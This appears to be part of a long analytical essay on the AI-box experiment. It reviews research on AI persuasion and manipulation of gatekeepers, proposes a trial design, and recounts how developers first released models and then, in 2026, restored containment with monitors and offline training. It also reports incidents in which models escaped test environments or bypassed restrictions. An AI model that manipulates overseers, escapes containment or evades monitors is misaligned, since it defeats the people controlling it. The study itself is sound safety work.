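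Wachowiak and colleagues also tested a defence. A second, weaker model monitored the conversation and privately warned the participant of possible manipulation. It could not block anything, but the AI's success rate fell to 30.4 per cent. The warnings also made people somewhat less willing to follow honest assistants. Yudkowsky's rules forbid the gatekeeper from consulting anyone, and this result suggests that the rule helps the AI player a great deal.

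### What differs for a gatekeeper

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the conditions in these studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. He finds little sign of AI changing minds outside the laboratory. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 per cent of the voters replied. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world, and rates AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

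The low response to campaign texts is not reassuring, because a gatekeeper gives the AI the attention that voters don't. But the gatekeeper may hold stronger views than the participants in these trials, none of whom had promised beforehand to hold a position, as the defender does in the 2002 dialogue.

The best evidence about firmer beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later. Such beliefs are thought to resist argument, so the result suggests that chatbots can weaken strong beliefs. But a gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment who lost a fifth of his confidence would normally still refuse to let the AI out.

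Preparation probably helps the gatekeeper. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson gives some protection, and a gatekeeper would presumably get much more training. In the Hackenburg opinion trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

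People may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought a machine's opinion was fixed and not worth disputing. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Still, the finding suggests that gatekeepers in the role-played runs, who knew their opponent was human, may have resisted more than they would have against a machine.

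Most trials also restrict the AI's methods. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. A boxed AI would have no reason to avoid manipulation. Linch points to an unauthorised experiment on Reddit in which researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o argue under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. It changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of the human users it was compared with. Users of the forum invite others to change their views, so this result too came from people willing to have their views challenged.

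An average shift on a scale also has no simple relation to a decision that a guard can't take back. Suppose a guard's willingness to open the box runs from 0 to 100, he opens it above 50, and he starts at 5. If the AI moves him by an average shift of 13 points, he reaches 18 and keeps the box shut. But individual shifts vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 1 guard in 80 would cross 50 after a neutral conversation, and about 1 in 18 after a conversation with the AI.

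The 20-point spread and the assumption that a determined guard moves as far as a survey participant are both made up for the example. Yudkowsky's two speakers disagreed about the second. The calculation only shows that an average shift far too small to persuade a typical guard could still matter to an organisation with many guards.

### The missing trial

Searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no controlled trial in which a language model plays the boxed AI and people play gatekeepers. Researchers have already developed most of the methods such a trial would need.

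The gatekeepers should be people who want to keep the AI in. Before each run, an interview of the kind Hal Finney proposed could screen out anyone who is merely curious about losing. Ideally, some gatekeepers would have jobs that involve refusing people access.

Gatekeepers also need something to lose. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch explains that the usual $20 would have meant nothing to a well-paid software engineer. A sponsor could instead offer each gatekeeper about a week of that person's own pay, to keep only if the AI stays in. If a charity of the gatekeeper's choice also lost a donation whenever the AI got out, refusing would matter outside the game. Paying people for good decisions is already normal in this field. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the people being persuaded earned $1 for choosing well.

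The experiment should measure whether the participant presses a release button, and a single press should be final. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) similarly used a concrete choice, asking 2,012 people to pick a book they would receive while the system secretly promoted some titles. Yudkowsky's ban on real bribes would still apply.

Chance would assign each gatekeeper to one of four conversations, all lasting at least two hours:

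- a language model with instructions to get out
- the same model, slowed to human speed and message length
- a skilled human who plays the AI
- the same model on a neutral subject, with the release button still available

Some people will press a button out of boredom or curiosity, so without the neutral conversation, a release would not be clear evidence of persuasion.

The researchers would fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. With about 140 runs in each group, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between release rates of 10 per cent and 2 per cent. If none of the 140 guards released the AI, the true rate for guards like them would probably be below about 2 per cent. Four groups of that size would need roughly 1,100 hours of conversation, about a quarter of what Hackenburg and colleagues collected in their four experiments. Repeating the trial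 with each new generation of models would show whether the release rate rises as models become more capable. No existing experiment can test this for determined guards.

Publishing the transcripts would be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 examples, because transcripts often contain personal details and because anyone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a more persuasive model. This gives Yudkowsky's secrecy a modern justification, though not one he gave. The researchers could still publish every outcome and let a few independent readers check the full logs for the guards' motives, as a commenter on Datawitch's report proposed for the role-played runs.

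Ethics committees might object to a trial designed to wear people down for two hours, and some models might refuse to take part. GPT-5.2 almost always refused when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. A developer could supply a version without such limits, but that would mean creating a more manipulative model to test how dangerous it would be.

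## Whether developers kept their systems in a box

Developers have seldom kept a language model behind a single guard, so researchers who wanted to run that trial would have to build the box themselves. The companies behind the leading chatbots released them to the public early and connected them to the internet soon afterwards.

### From web searches to agents

LaMDA in 2022 was not sealed off, but it was closer to being boxed than the chatbots that followed, since normally only Google's staff could use it. Members of the public could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched the live web while it talked to them. After Sydney's behaviour embarrassed the company in February 2023, Microsoft shortened the conversations but kept the web search.

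LaMDA later left internal testing. On 21 March 2023, nine months after Lemoine's story broke, Google opened Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, to users in the United States and Britain. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT and Bing, and Lemoine's campaign seems to have had nothing to do with the release.

Two days later OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, add-ons that let it use other services. OpenAI's browsing plugin could read web pages but could not fill in forms. Plugins from companies such as Expedia and Instacart let ChatGPT look up flights or start a grocery order.

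The restriction on forms did not last. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision). Operator clicked and typed in a web browser, so it could fill in forms and place orders. That July OpenAI built similar abilities into ChatGPT for paying subscribers.

Operator asked its user to approve important steps, such as submitting an order. The user could refuse, which made them a gatekeeper in a small way. But the user had set the task and wanted it finished, while the guard in the 2002 dialogue starts out wanting to keep the AI in the box. An agent needs little persuasion to get approval for something its user has already requested.

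These products let customers use a model, but the weights stayed on the company's servers. An AI would still have to copy the weights off those servers to run beyond its developer's control. Most commercial chatbots have more than the single text channel that the 2002 box allowed, but they still run on computers their developers control. Developers who publish their weights have given up that barrier too.

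### Why nobody had to be persuaded

Developers earn nothing from a chatbot sealed off from customers, because customers pay for its answers. They will usually pay more for a chatbot that can look things up and act on what it finds.

Lukas Gloor's forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how this incentive could open the box gradually. Companies have useful systems long before they have dangerous ones, and they sell the useful ones and connect them to the internet. Safety groups may start testing new models for dangerous abilities, but by then the industry's habit is "release by default". A worrying test result at one company would have to trigger a switch to keeping new models offline, and Gloor thought the political mechanisms for that would be hard to build. Each release is also only a little more capable than the last, so nobody faces a single, momentous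 decision like the gatekeeper's.

One commenter on the post expected businesses to adopt AI "at about the bare-minimum level of competence and profitability". If that is right, AI will always leave the box well before it reaches the level the 2002 claim was about.

Bing's history fits this argument, since Microsoft relaxed its limits on conversation length when customers wanted longer chats. If the argument is right, developers opened their boxes before any AI had a reason to try persuasion, and the claim about persuasion could still be true.

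### The dispute over the boxing debate

Early writers on AI risk debated whether a superhuman AI could escape and reach the internet. As far as Gloor knew, none of them, himself included, had pointed out that companies might connect early general-purpose systems to it themselves. He thought they could have foreseen this, and that people could otherwise have started sooner on shared safety tests that would trigger a slowdown across the industry. He conceded that predicting today's language models would have been a lot to ask before OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. But he thought the moment when the public would notice AI was foreseeable by the time of GPT-3 in 2020.

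Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk since before the chatbots, replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios. His 2015 paper with Yampolskiy and his 2018 book chapter both discussed the financial incentives to deploy ever more sophisticated narrow systems until one became generally intelligent. A diagram in the 2018 chapter showed escape from a box as only one way an AI could get out, and an irrelevant one if somebody released it anyway. Sotala admitted that he had not foreseen the culture of releasing general-purpose models.

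Sotala's examples show that Gloor's criticism doesn't hold for every early writer, but it seems fair as a description of what most of them talked about. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who argued that a box would fail but did not predict that companies would use one.

Some contributors to online discussions of AI safety have a different complaint. They agree with Yudkowsky that a box could not hold a superhuman AI, but think his success discouraged safety advocates from asking for boxes. In their view, companies therefore felt no pressure from those advocates when they began connecting models to the internet. One contributor wondered whether such pressure would have delayed Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT plugins by a year or two, but acknowledged that nobody can know. Another argued that even an imperfect box might slow an AI down or give some warning, and compared it to a handicap in chess.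 This contributor would lose to the chess program Stockfish if it played without its queen, but would usually win if it also gave up its rooks.

The 2002 argument gave no reason to abandon boxes for weaker systems, and both Chalmers and Yampolskiy still saw some use in confinement. Others in the same discussions denied that there was ever a consensus against using boxes in the meantime. Some had objected when OpenAI trained WebGPT, a 2021 research model, to answer questions by browsing the web. So advocates did not drop the idea entirely, but they seem to have done little to press companies to adopt it.

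More pressure would probably also have achieved little in 2023. Microsoft reportedly released Bing's chatbot despite a warning from OpenAI, and an outside campaign would presumably have had less influence. A campaign might have had more effect earlier, before companies were competing for customers.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that it concerned transhuman AI, so what companies did with chatbots has no bearing on it. A commenter on Gloor's post comes close to this position. The commenter thinks of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as focusing on "the last AI", after which people would not need to invent anything else. The commenter argues that making that system safe is probably a categorically different problem from making its predecessors safe.

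The 2002 text makes a claim about a transhuman AI, and no chatbot release shows whether such an AI could persuade a guard. But if one develops out of commercial products, its developer will have to start isolating its systems after years of releasing them to the public, despite pressure from customers and competitors to keep them open. The situation the claim describes may therefore never arise, even if the claim is true.

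Another commenter on Gloor's post argued that an AI without a robot body could have very large effects just by convincing people to do things. This danger is broader than the release of a boxed AI, because it could also come from an AI that isn't in a box.

### The partial return of containment in 2026

In 2026 two leading developers restored some of their systems' isolation. OpenAI announced its first steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also tightened the separation between its research systems and the internet, so that no single barrier's failure would let a model through.

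In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause also covered using those models with tools. On 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI called a full safety case, of the kind other safety-critical industries use, an "aspirational north star".

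OpenAI then made it a general rule to train frontier models without internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. On 18 November the company set out the whole arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to test the barriers continually. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

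Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it described a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspicious ones. When a model tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that in October the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

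These measures show that developers do not always follow commercial incentives. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watched, and said that securing its research systems had caused great expense and delay. But the ban on internet access applies only to training and other research, before customers are using a model. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's staff can use it with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. Public release comes later, after further tests.

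The procedure is close to the defender's 2002 proposal to keep the AI isolated until its developers are satisfied and then let it out. OpenAI has replaced the single gatekeeper with an organisation that reviews test results, so a model would have to impress several people and might not talk to any of them. A model could still get past this review by behaving well only to pass its tests, the kind of persuasion without conversation that Chalmers had foreseen.

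### Whether a model persuaded a guard

In the incidents that led to these measures, models in training, testing or internal use gained access or acted online in ways their developers had not intended. Sometimes they got around restrictions, and sometimes they used connections that people had left open. Neither company has described a model persuading an employee to give it access, and the news reports do not mention one either.

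Human mistakes did contribute to some of these failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes an open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) therefore distinguishes Anthropic's models, which had received internet access by accident, from OpenAI's, which had escaped. Accidental access does not show that a model persuaded anyone, so these cases are no evidence for the disputed part of the claim.

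They are also poor evidence that the models wanted freedom. Anthropic judged its models' actions in the earlier incidents misaligned, but found that the models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given. In some cases they tried to stop the task, and they never tried to hide what they had done. The agent whose actions led to OpenAI's September pause was also working on a training task. A model can evidently breach its restrictions while trying to finish its work, which neither speaker considered in 2002.

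Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which might be reluctant to admit that a machine had manipulated an employee. But they have disclosed other embarrassing failures. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also wrote their own reports on OpenAI's July incident, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI's staff were slow to act in September, though nothing suggests that the model had persuaded them to wait. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it 3 minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. The August statement had set a stricter standard for the most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. Applied to the AI-box experiment, that rule would have an undecided guard keep the AI in the box.

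The person who responds to such an alarm need not talk to the model. OpenAI's automated monitors check the model's actions and any available reasoning, and pass only some cases to staff. A model trying to talk its way out would usually have to get past other AI systems first, and the experiments on human persuasion cannot show how hard that would be.
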